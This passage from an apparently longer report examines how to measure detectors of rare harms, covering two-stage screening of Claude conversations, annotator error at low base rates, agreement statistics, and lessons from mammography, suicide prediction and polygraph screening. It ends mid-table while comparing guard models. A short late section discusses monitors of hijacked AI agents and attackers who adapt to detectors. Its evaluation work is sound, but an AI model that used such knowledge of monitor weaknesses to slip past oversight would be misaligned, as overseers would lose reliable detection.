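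The combined method saved the most when errors were rarest. On the breast cancer data, the scores were such a poor guide that using them alone was slightly worse than random sampling, but adding groups made the results better than random. On the smaller set of digits, adding groups made the estimate less precise. Marchant and Rubinstein's adaptive method outperformed the combined method on MNIST, with a figure of 10.31 at 100 labels and a larger lead at 1,400 labels.

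Marsigli and Lopez de Haro estimated the overall error rate, so their savings may not carry over to recall. When a harm is rare, most errors are often false alarms, which are easy to find because the detector flagged them.

### Screening Claude conversations in two stages

*Who's in Charge?* used two models to look for rare harms in 1,499,397 Claude conversations. A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. It kept 110,233 conversations (7.35%). A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated how severe each potential harm was.

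About 1,140 conversations in this sample (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. Severe potential for users to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions was less common, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. In 0.048% of conversations, Opus also flagged signs that the user's beliefs had already been distorted, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had already acted out of line with their own values.

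The researchers checked the first stage by running both models on 5,000 conversations from user feedback data. Haiku discarded 12.07% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on any measure. If Haiku missed the same share in ordinary traffic, correcting for its misses would raise the rate of severe reality distortion from 0.076% to 0.086%. That would add about 150 conversations to the 1,140 already found, which is more than twice the margin of sampling error.

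Haiku may have done worse on ordinary traffic. It kept 21.6% of the feedback conversations, nearly three times the share it kept of the main sample, so the two collections differ. The check also treats Opus's ratings as correct, so a case that both models overlooked would not count as a miss.

Screening can also prevent false alarms. *Who's in Charge?* raises this possibility but does not test it. Haiku discarded about 1.39 million conversations. If Opus had rated them all and wrongly called 0.1% severe, it would have added about 1,390 false cases, more than the total the paper reported. The published rate could therefore be too low because of Haiku's misses or too high because of Opus's remaining false alarms.

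### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers face the same problem when they search large collections of documents for evidence. Software ranks the documents, reviewers read the most promising ones, and the rest go unread. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a check in which reviewers read a random sample of the unread documents to estimate elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant. Reviewers often used a sample of 2,399 documents because that gives a margin of error of two percentage points with 95% confidence.

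A margin of error of two percentage points is far too wide when relevant documents are rare. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 relevant documents and leave 990,000 unread, so that two per cent of the unread documents is 19,800. Even if a sample of 2,399 unread documents contained nothing relevant, by the rule of three the unread documents could still include about 1,240 relevant ones, and recall could be as low as 45%. Grossman and Cormack (2021) warn in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that samples of this size may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

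The same check would work on the conversations that Haiku discarded. To show that Haiku kept at least 90% of the severe reality distortion cases, the researchers would need evidence that it discarded no more than about 127. By the rule of three, they would have to find no such cases in a random sample of about 33,000 discarded conversations. Opus could rate that many for less than a third of the cost of the 110,233 it had already rated, and people could check the few it rated severe. Sampling more heavily from risky topics could reduce the number needed. For example, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

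Sampling the discarded items measures only what the first stage missed. Grossman and Cormack point out that overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage. If a keyword search finds 70% of relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those and human reviewers recognize 75% of what remains, overall recall is 42%. If Haiku kept 88% of the severe cases and Opus recognized 90% of those, together they would find 79%.

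Grossman and Cormack also insist that the people who label the sample not know what the system decided. Reviewers who know that the system discarded a document may expect it to be irrelevant and overlook the misses they are looking for. Mixing discarded and flagged documents in one batch, with the scores hidden, avoids giving them that clue.

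## Can human labels be trusted for rare cases?

Every method for counting missed cases relies on correct human labels for the sample. When cases are rare, a labelling error rate that would be harmless for common cases can make the labels nearly useless.

### A small error rate in a large class

Suppose annotators read 100,000 messages, of which 100 show suicidal intent. They recognize all 100, but they also wrongly mark 0.5% of the other 99,900, perhaps by misreading a joke or pressing the wrong key. That adds about 500 false cases, five for each real one, and makes the base rate appear to be 0.6% instead of 0.1%.

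A perfect detector would flag the 100 real cases and nothing else. Scored against these labels, it looks poor:

| Annotators' errors | Detector's precision | Detector's recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless messages | 100% | 17% | 0.29 |
| Miss 20% of real cases | 80% | 100% | 0.89 |
| Both | 80% | 14% | 0.24 |

A worse detector can score higher. If half of the false cases are song lyrics, a detector trained on similar labels might flag those 250 cases along with the 100 real ones. Its F1 against the labels would be 0.74, although 71% of its flags would be wrong.

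Having a second person reread every message the annotators marked takes little work, because they marked only 600 of the 100,000. If the second reader makes independent mistakes at the same rate, only two or three false cases will remain. But the second reader may well misread the same lyrics as the first, and rereading marked messages won't find cases the first reader missed.

### People miss more when targets are rare

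Those misses become more common as cases become rarer. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a target that was present at one of three frequencies. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives the miss rate at each frequency. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 people, half of whom could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this in a hospital. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, and later showed the same 100 images to six of them in one sitting.

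| Experiment | Missed at 50% | Missed at 10% | Missed at 1–2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, 2005 | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Evans and colleagues, radiologists | 12% | – | 30% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often notice a rare target but have already pressed "absent" out of habit. They doubted that this would affect radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. The hospital result is evidence against this view, since all six radiologists in the later session found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, though Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. The correction result is also uncertain, because misses still rose from 4% to 10% and a group of ten people is too small to rule out a real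 increase.

The largest synthesis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people were told after each answer whether they had been right. The average shift is probably overestimated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

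People may be even more likely to miss extremely rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

### Categories can widen as cases become scarce

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite effect. Participants judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call purplish dots blue. Warnings, instructions to be consistent and payment for consistency did not prevent this.

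Of their seven studies, the one most similar to text annotation used 240 written research proposals, which participants approved or rejected on ethical grounds. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. If annotators did the same as harmful messages became rarer, they would start to count milder cases, and a real fall in harm could go partly unnoticed.

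Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the contradiction largely to feedback. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people told whether each answer was correct became stricter about calling a dot blue, while those not told became more lenient. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people widened the category only if they had not already done the task with feedback.

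Widening is the less dependable of the two effects. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected judgements of skin lesions from 803 users of a medical labelling app. With feedback, users were clearly stricter when 20% of the lesions were cancers than when half were. Without feedback, they were slightly more lenient at 20%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite studies that found widening in judgements of women's body size but not men's. They also cite a study in which adding more extreme examples of the rare category reduced or removed the widening.

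### What annotators see changes how they label

Annotation projects often give feedback by mixing gold items, whose correct labels are already known, with the unlabelled ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the makeup of the gold items matters. On the same app, 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells, but the share among the gold images was either 20% or 50%. Half of the groups answered yes or no, and the others gave a probability.

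Balanced gold items reduced misses and increased false alarms. With gold items at 20%, combining nine yes-or-no answers per image missed 28% of the cancerous cells, while averaging nine probabilities missed considerably fewer. Rescaling the probabilities to match the known answers, first for each person and then for the group average, produced the fewest misses in that condition, about 9%. Rescaling only the individuals' answers raised the group's misses to about 55%.

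Adding annotators does not always help. In a laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed, students missed 51% of cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images, and majority votes of seven students missed slightly more. If seven annotators each independently miss 30% of cases, their majority vote misses 13%, but if each misses 60%, the vote misses 71%.

These remedies need care at lower base rates. The best procedure with gold items at 20% wrongly marked about 3% of healthy cells. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same error rates would produce about 33 false cases for each real one. A lenient first reading therefore makes sense only if someone checks the marked messages afterward. Ideally, these would be mixed with a similar number of unmarked messages so that true cases are less rare.

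The experiments also suggest that annotators may apply different standards to enriched and natural samples. Annotators who get feedback will probably be stricter about what counts as harm in a natural sample, where they may miss real cases, and more lenient in an enriched one. If they get no feedback, it is hard to predict which sample they will judge more strictly. So a team that measures a detector's recall on an enriched sample and its false positive rate on ordinary traffic may be combining two definitions of harm. Using the same mix of gold items in both samples should reduce the difference, though none of these studies tested this on text with a base rate near 0.1%.

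Repeating some items without telling annotators can reveal whether their standards have changed. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators labeled 80 items twice. Between two batches, the share of items from 2026 papers that one annotator labeled "annoying" rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. Among that annotator's repeated items, two changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way. That is too few changes to confirm a shift, so checking a rare label this way requires repeating many items that truly fit the label.

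### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

Researchers usually check labels by having two people annotate the same items and calculating Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two labelers would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. If both mark 0.2% of messages, they would agree on 99.6% by chance, nearly always because neither marked the message. If they actually agree on 99.8%, kappa is only 0.50.

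The next table compares three invented pairs of annotators, each of whom disagree on 20 of 10,000 messages.

| | Common cases | Rare cases, some agreement | Rare cases, no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mark | 4,990 | 10 | 0 |
| Only one marks | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Neither marks | 4,990 | 9,970 | 9,980 |
| Observed agreement | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.996 | 0.50 | −0.001 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
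| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Positive agreement | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0 |

Many researchers regard the low kappa as a paradox and use other measures. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. For two labels, *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives expected agreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of items marked. In the middle column, that makes expected agreement 0.4% instead of 99.6%, so AC1 stays close to the observed agreement. Prevalence-adjusted kappa, which *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports alongside AC1, depends only on observed agreement.

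One advantage of AC1 is that it often varied less from sample to sample than kappa did in simulations cited by *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026). But the paper also cites Vach and Gerke's objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of agreement instead of giving a better estimate of the same quantity. This matters in the last column, where the annotators never agree on a positive case, yet AC1 is 0.998.

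Positive agreement is twice the number of messages both annotators mark, divided by the total number of marks they make. It ignores messages that neither marks, so easy negatives cannot raise it. It does not correct for chance, which matters when cases are common but hardly matters when they are rare. Two people who each marked 0.2% of messages at random would have a positive agreement of only about 0.002. For rare cases, kappa is almost the same number. Positive agreement is also the F1 of one annotator scored against the other, so it is the F1 a second human would get on the same test.

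Neither measure is reliable when there are only a few cases. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of 100 posts, of which one is hateful. If one annotator marks it and the other marks nothing, they agree on 99% of posts and kappa is zero. The zero correctly reflects their disagreement on that one post, but one post is almost no evidence of how they would do on the next 50 hateful ones. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 for some of its checks, where one annotator had given every item the common label, and relies on AC1 and observed agreement to argue that the labels are sound. Those two measures support that claim only for the common label. Publishing the four counts, as in the table, shows readers how much evidence there is on the rare label.

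### Disagreement that is not error

Some disagreement would remain even if labelers made no mistakes. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental-health situations. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability and says experts sometimes differ about what the best response is.

How good 71–77% agreement is depends on what share of responses the clinicians approved of, and OpenAI did not publish that share. If each clinician approved of half, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54; if each approved of 80%, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28. The clinicians also judged the quality of replies to difficult conversations, not whether a message shows suicidal intent, so their agreement cannot be used as an error rate for OpenAI's estimates of how common such messages are.

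Values are even more open to interpretation. A sentence that urges people not to boast might reasonably count as humility or as interpersonal conformity, but annotators of the ValueEval'24 data often recorded only one value, and the scoring counts predicting the other as an error.

Toxic language raises the same problem. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021), participants had at least some disagreement about 85% of comments, including about whether they were comfortable seeing them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that members of one community can disagree about slurs that some of them have reclaimed, so a single label for the community loses real disagreement.

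Majority labels are simple and remove isolated slips, but they also remove minority readings, which makes rare values look rarer. If one reader in five would see humility in a certain kind of sentence, a majority of five annotators will mark it in only about 6% of those sentences.

In expert adjudication, an experienced person settles disputed labels. This works better for questions with a fairly definite answer, such as whether a message states a plan for suicide, than for questions about values, where the adjudicator may just be replacing one defensible reading with another. Training and discussion can also make annotators more consistent. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) reports that agreement scores averaged 0.248 higher with group training and weekly meetings than in comparable crowd-labelled data. However, people who talk every week may also come to share the same mistakes.

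**Scoring against the spread of opinions** keeps every annotator's label. If two of five annotators see humility in a sentence, a detector gets the best score by giving it a probability of 0.4. Under a majority label, it would get the best score by giving a probability of zero. Scoring against the spread is the fairest of the three methods for contested values, but five annotators give only a rough estimate of what people in general would say, since two out of five is compatible with a true share anywhere from 5% to 85%.

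It also treats mistakes as opinions. If each of five annotators wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless messages, about 2.5% of those messages will have at least one stray mark. At a base rate of 0.1%, that is 25 apparently contested messages for each real case. Asking the same people again helps separate mistakes from opinions, because someone who holds a different view should give the same answer twice. The two annotators who labelled 80 items twice repeated their own labels only 76% and 84% of the time, so some of their apparent disagreement was probably inconsistency.

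## What can be learned from medical and security screening?

Doctors and security agencies have long screened for rare cases. Their experience suggests that a test can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false, provided that a better test follows it and someone has decided how many false alarms to accept for each case found.

### Three screening programmes

Breast cancer screening is the best documented of the three. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) covers 458,175 examinations with a three-dimensional form of mammography at US clinics between 2011 and 2018. Per 1,000 examinations, radiologists called back about 83 women for more tests, of whom 5.8 had cancer and about 78 did not. Radiologists missed another 0.8 cancers. Their recall was 87.4% and their precision was 6.9%.

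England calls back fewer women. Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level* reports that 68,664 women had further checks in 2023–24 and 16,677 of them had cancer, a precision of 24%. The latest official figures, in NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026), are 19,291 cancers found among 2.15 million women in 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000. English women have mammograms less often than most of the women in the US study, so there are more cancers to find in each round. But most of the gap in precision comes from England having roughly a third as many false alarms per 1,000 women. These figures don't show whether English readers also miss more cancers.

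Predicting suicide from health records is much harder. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes models that score patients after mental health appointments. For the 90 days after a visit, their AUROC was 0.851 for suicide attempts and 0.861 for suicide deaths. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, 5.4% attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide. Although the AUROCs are almost equal, precision is about 20 times as high for attempts because they are far more common than deaths.

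*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review of 64 models, found that most had a precision below 1% for predicting deaths. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled newer results from 53 studies. For deaths, recall was 45% and precision was 6%, at a base rate of 0.7%. They calculate that a similar algorithm would have a precision of about 0.1% in the general population, where about 0.01% of people die by suicide each year. They conclude that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are less pessimistic and identify five models that performed well on new data. The two 2025 reviews can both be right, because a model can rank patients well and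 still have low precision when deaths are rare.

Suicide prediction models forecast what a person will do over weeks or months. Recognizing suicidal intent that a message already expresses should be easier, so a detector's precision may not be as low as theirs.

The third case is a calculation about lie detectors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) analyzes a hypothetical group of 10,000 US government employees, 10 of them spies, who take a polygraph test with an AUROC of 0.90, which is generous because the median in laboratory studies was 0.86. With a sensitive threshold, 1,606 people fail, including eight spies, while with a strict one, 41 people fail, including two spies. The strict threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, even though it misses eight of the ten spies.

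| | Mammography, US | Suicide deaths, top 5% of scores | Polygraph, sensitive | Polygraph, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.66% | about 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Recall | 87% | 48% | 80% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 7.8% | about 5% | 16% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 6.9% | 0.26% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| False alarms per case found | 13 | 384 | 200 | 20 |

The strict polygraph's precision is not far below that of mammography. But a woman who is called back after a mammogram has more scans and perhaps a biopsy, which usually show within weeks whether she has cancer. The National Research Council points out that no more accurate test exists to follow a failed polygraph. It therefore advises agencies, if they use the polygraph at all, to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for action against an employee. It also warns that too much faith in the test could lead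 agencies to relax other security measures.

### Adding a second test

The mammography data show what a second stage can do. After further imaging, radiologists recommended a biopsy for 7,546 of the 38,203 women they had called back, and 2,429 of those had cancer. Precision rose from 6.9% to 32.2%, and about 86% of the false alarms were gone. Recall fell from 87% to about 80%, because 209 cancers from the first stage were not among the women with a recommended biopsy. (Some of those women may simply have had no follow-up scan on record within the study's 90-day limit.)

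Suppose, for example, that a million messages include 1,000 true cases. The first detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. A second detector reads only the messages the first has flagged, and on those messages it has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Set-up | Messages for the second test | True cases flagged | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
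| First test only | – | 900 | 9,990 | 90% | 8% |
| Both tests, unrelated errors | 10,890 | 810 | 500 | 81% | 62% |
| Both tests, second repeats half of the false alarms | 10,890 | 810 | 4,995 | 81% | 14% |
| Second test identical to the first | 10,890 | 900 | 9,990 | 90% | 8% |
| More lenient first test, unrelated errors | 50,920 | 873 | 2,498 | 87% | 26% |

If the two tests' errors are unrelated, their ratios of recall to false positive rate multiply. A positive result on the first test raises the odds that a message is a true case by a factor of 90, and a positive result on the second raises them by another factor of 18. Using both tests lowers recall, because the second can remove true cases but not add any. Making the first test more lenient (here, a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 5%) recovers some of the lost recall, but sends nearly five times as many messages to the second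 test.

A second test improves precision less when it makes the same errors as the first. The false alarms that reach it are unusual harmless messages, such as song lyrics about death, and whatever misled the first test may mislead the second. A second test with a false positive rate of 5% on ordinary messages could easily have a rate of 50% on these. Its false positive rate therefore has to be measured on harmless messages that the first test flagged.

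Two language models that read the same message will probably make many of the same errors. A biopsy helps after a mammogram because it examines the tissue itself rather than another image. The nearest equivalent for text would be a second test that uses different information, such as the rest of the conversation or the person's answer to a direct question.

The second stage of screening also has to be accurate. Many developers of suicide-prediction models intend them as a first stage, followed by a clinician's risk assessment. But Spittal and colleagues found that traditional risk assessment scales are about as inaccurate as the models. They also judged that the models fully met one of 12 established principles for screening programmes and partly met another.

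### Clear-cut cases make a test look better

A medical test looks more accurate when researchers try it on severe cases and healthy people than when clinics use it on everyone who comes in. This is called the spectrum effect, and it happens because mild cases are harder to recognize and people with similar symptoms but without the disease are harder to rule out.

Spittal and colleagues' results for self-harm are consistent with it. Case-control studies start with known cases and choose people to compare them with, while cohort studies follow a whole group of patients.

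| Prediction of self-harm | Case-control studies | Cohort studies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates pooled | 13 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 82% | 46% |
| False positive rate | 9% | 5% |

Some of the fall in recall probably comes from stricter thresholds in the cohort studies, since their false positive rate is also lower. Thresholds can't explain the fall in AUROC. But the studies used different algorithms and patients, so the choice of cases and controls may not explain the whole gap.

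That choice varies a lot. Among the studies in the review, Cansel and colleagues compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy volunteers and had a false positive rate of 12.5%. Walsh and colleagues used patients who had injured themselves by accident or without suicidal intent, and their false positive rate was 42%. (Their algorithm also caught 98% of attempts, compared with 78% for Cansel's, so part of the difference comes from a more lenient threshold.)

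A text detector has the same problem if its true cases come from a suicide support forum and its harmless cases come from posts about cooking. Recalculating precision at the real base rate would not fix this.

### Putting a price on a miss

Whether 13 or 200 false alarms per case are too many depends on the harm done by a miss and by a false alarm. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which includes both in the score. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula:

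net benefit = π · recall − (1 − π) · false positive rate · w, where w = t / (1 − t)

Here *t* is the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the weight *w* by comparing the benefit *P* of treating someone who has the disease with the harm *L* of treating someone who doesn't. For a patient whose probability of disease is *p*, treatment is worthwhile if *p* · *P* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *L*. The two sides are equal at the threshold, where *t* / (1 − *t*) = *L* / *P*, so *w* is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of finding one case. A doctor who would do a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not below it, accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found.

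Vickers and colleagues use the example of men with a raised blood marker, 10% of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. A further test has a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 10%. At *t* = 10%, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, which is equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Doing a biopsy on every man has a net benefit of zero. At *t* = 5%, the net benefit is 0.035 for the test and 0.053 for a biopsy on every man, so a doctor who would do a biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer should skip the test and do a biopsy on everyone. A decision curve plots net benefit against *t* for each option, including treating everyone and treating no one. Here, the lines for the test and for universal biopsy cross at about 7%.

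Ranking detectors by net benefit can reverse their ranking by F1. In the next table, the three thresholds of the invented detector of suicidal intent are treated as three separate detectors, with 10 true cases in 10,000 messages. The last four rows give net benefit, measured in found cases per 10,000 messages.

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases found / false alarms | 5 / 5 | 8 / 40 | 9 / 150 |
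| F1 | **0.50** | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| A found case is worth 5 false alarms | **4.0** | 0 | −21 |
| Worth 20 | 4.8 | **6.0** | 1.5 |
| Worth 50 | 4.9 | **7.2** | 6.0 |
| Worth 200 | 5.0 | 7.8 | **8.3** |

The detector with the best F1 has the lowest net benefit once finding a case is worth as much as avoiding 50 false alarms. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one finds three more cases but adds 35 false alarms, so it increases net benefit if finding a case is worth avoiding more than about 12 false alarms. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one increases net benefit only if that figure is above 110.

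Choosing a threshold by Youden's J also fixes how many false alarms a found case is worth. If *w* is π / (1 − π), the formula reduces to π × J, so maximizing J means using the base rate as the probability threshold for acting. At a base rate of 0.1%, this treats each found case as worth 999 false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues object that the base rate is almost never the right threshold in medicine.

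They criticise F1 even more strongly, because it was the only one of the 32 measures they examined that failed both of their tests. The first test was whether a measure gives its best expected score to a model with the correct probabilities. The second was whether it either leaves out the consequences of errors or includes them properly. In their case study, a model for ovarian tumours gave probabilities that were too low, and correcting them worsened most of the summary measures based on counts of right and wrong classifications.

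The most common objection to net benefit is that nobody knows how to weigh the harm against the benefit. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that both are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues reply that without a threshold, nobody could act on a predicted risk of 40%. This is a good reply, since every threshold in use implies some weighting, but it doesn't establish which weighting is right. For the ovarian model, clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting between 19 and 1.5 unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. A detector that has the highest net benefit over the whole plausible range is a safe choice. If the detectors' net benefit curves cross within that range, people have to settle the disagreement about values themselves.

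Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that net benefit describes only one threshold at a time, and that averaging it over several has no clear meaning when patients disagree about how bad a treatment's side effects are. They propose averaging the harm from errors over a plausible range of thresholds, using a modified Brier score. (The ordinary Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1.) In their breast cancer example, guidelines recommend preventive treatment at risk thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. A model trained for decisions at 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four they compared, but the best modified score over that range.

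They also note that net benefit assumes each decision is independent. If reviewers can read only 500 messages a day, flagging one message displaces another, so the share of true cases among the 500 highest-ranked messages is a suitable measure.

Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should take the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant, just as a commuter should take the bus that has been faster on average. This makes sense for someone who has to choose today. But the middle threshold's advantage over the high one in the table above depends on three messages and could be due to sampling error, so a team that can wait should label more messages before choosing.

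### What a diagnostic study has to report

Medical journals use a checklist called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), which the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* explains. The 2015 version asks researchers to report, among other things:

- how they found and selected participants;
- the threshold for a positive result, and whether they fixed it in advance;
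- whether the people who read the test knew the true diagnosis, or the reverse;
- how they handled missing and unclear results;
- how severe the disease was in the people who had it, and what other conditions the rest had;
- the full table of test results against true diagnoses, and confidence intervals for the accuracy estimates.

The item on severity and other conditions lets readers judge the spectrum effect. A safety benchmark could meet that item by reporting how many of its true cases are explicit and how many of its harmless examples are hard negatives.

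Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 240 people and added or changed 18 items for AI-based tests in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The additions cover where the data came from and how researchers used it, how they evaluated the AI system, and whether the system might treat some groups unfairly. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* also covers the test's intended use and how it fits into an existing workflow.

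A reporting checklist helps only if researchers follow it, and it doesn't require the test itself to perform well. Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies. Researchers stated that they followed STARD or a similar guideline in only nine of them, and explained how they had chosen their sample size in only 11. Spittal and colleagues judged just three of the studies to be at low risk of bias.

Breast screening programs also check individual readers. US experts consider it acceptable for a radiologist to call back 5–12% of women and to have a recall above 75%. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, last updated in 2026, 94% of radiologists met the standard for recall and 72% met the one for callbacks. In earlier data from Onega and colleagues, only 34% were within the acceptable range on every measure. The average can therefore be good even when many readers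 fall short on at least one measure. Similarly, a detector that does well on average may fall short in some of the products or languages in which it is used.

### Where the comparison with AI safety breaks down

**Chatbot conversations change faster than mammograms.** Recall for standard digital mammography was 86.9% in US data from 2007–2013 and 87.6% in data from 2011–2018, which is stable enough for a benchmark to remain useful for years. A chatbot, its users and their slang can all change within months, so an earlier false positive rate may no longer apply.

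**Security screening, unlike cancer screening, looks for people who may try to avoid detection, such as spies.** The National Research Council notes that people can consciously alter every bodily signal the polygraph measures, and that the people who pose the most serious threats have the strongest reasons to learn how. Recall measured on people who aren't trying to evade a test may therefore overestimate recall on the people it is most important to detect. The same applies to detectors of fraud or of requests for weapons instructions. It applies less to detectors of suicidal intent, although someone who fears that being flagged will bring the police may also choose their words carefully.

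**Often no later event confirms a case.** US researchers can count missed cancers because registries record which women were diagnosed within 12 months of a clear mammogram. Onega and colleagues note that another national mammography database isn't linked to cancer registries, so it can't be used to calculate recall. No registry records which messages expressed suicidal intent or which chatbot replies undermined someone's judgement, and a value such as humility has no later event to record. Polygraph screening has the same weakness. The National Research Council found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging answers to its screening questions.

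Even where there is an outcome to check a flag against, acting on the flag can change that outcome. If a flagged person gets help and survives, the records will show a false alarm. A prevention programme that worked well would therefore make its detector appear less precise.

**One person produces many messages.** A woman has a mammogram every year or every few years, but someone may send a chatbot 100 messages in a week. If the false positive rate is 0.4% per message and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag that week is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 33%. If 0.15% of users show suicidal intent, fewer than one in 200 flagged users would be a true case, even if the detector found all of them. In practice, false flags would probably cluster among people such as nurses and songwriters, so fewer users would be falsely flagged, but they would be flagged repeatedly.

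Repeated messages can also help, because a person at risk who sends several revealing messages gives the detector several chances to identify them. But in a test set, several messages from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. If 100 true cases come from 20 people who wrote five messages each, and the detector's results for messages by the same person have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33, unrelated messages. The confidence intervals in the US mammography study account for this kind of correlation between examinations of the same woman, by the same radiologist and at the same clinic.

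## How should a detector of rare harms be tested and reported?

A detector of rare harms needs one test on several hundred true cases to measure recall and another on a large sample of ordinary traffic to measure false alarms. Combining the results with a plausible range of base rates shows what share of the detector's flags will be correct. Few published evaluations do all of this.

### What researchers and companies report now

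Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked or otherwise abnormal AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the sessions in test sets that mixed normal and abnormal sessions, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four evaluations included a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed better evaluations.

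Tests of guard models, which screen chatbot prompts and replies, also tend to contain a far higher share of harmful items than real traffic. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models on about 200 items from each of six public benchmarks. Half of the items were harmful. The precision figures below are calculated from the published error rates.

| Guard model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Precision if half are harmful | Precision at a 0.05% base rate |
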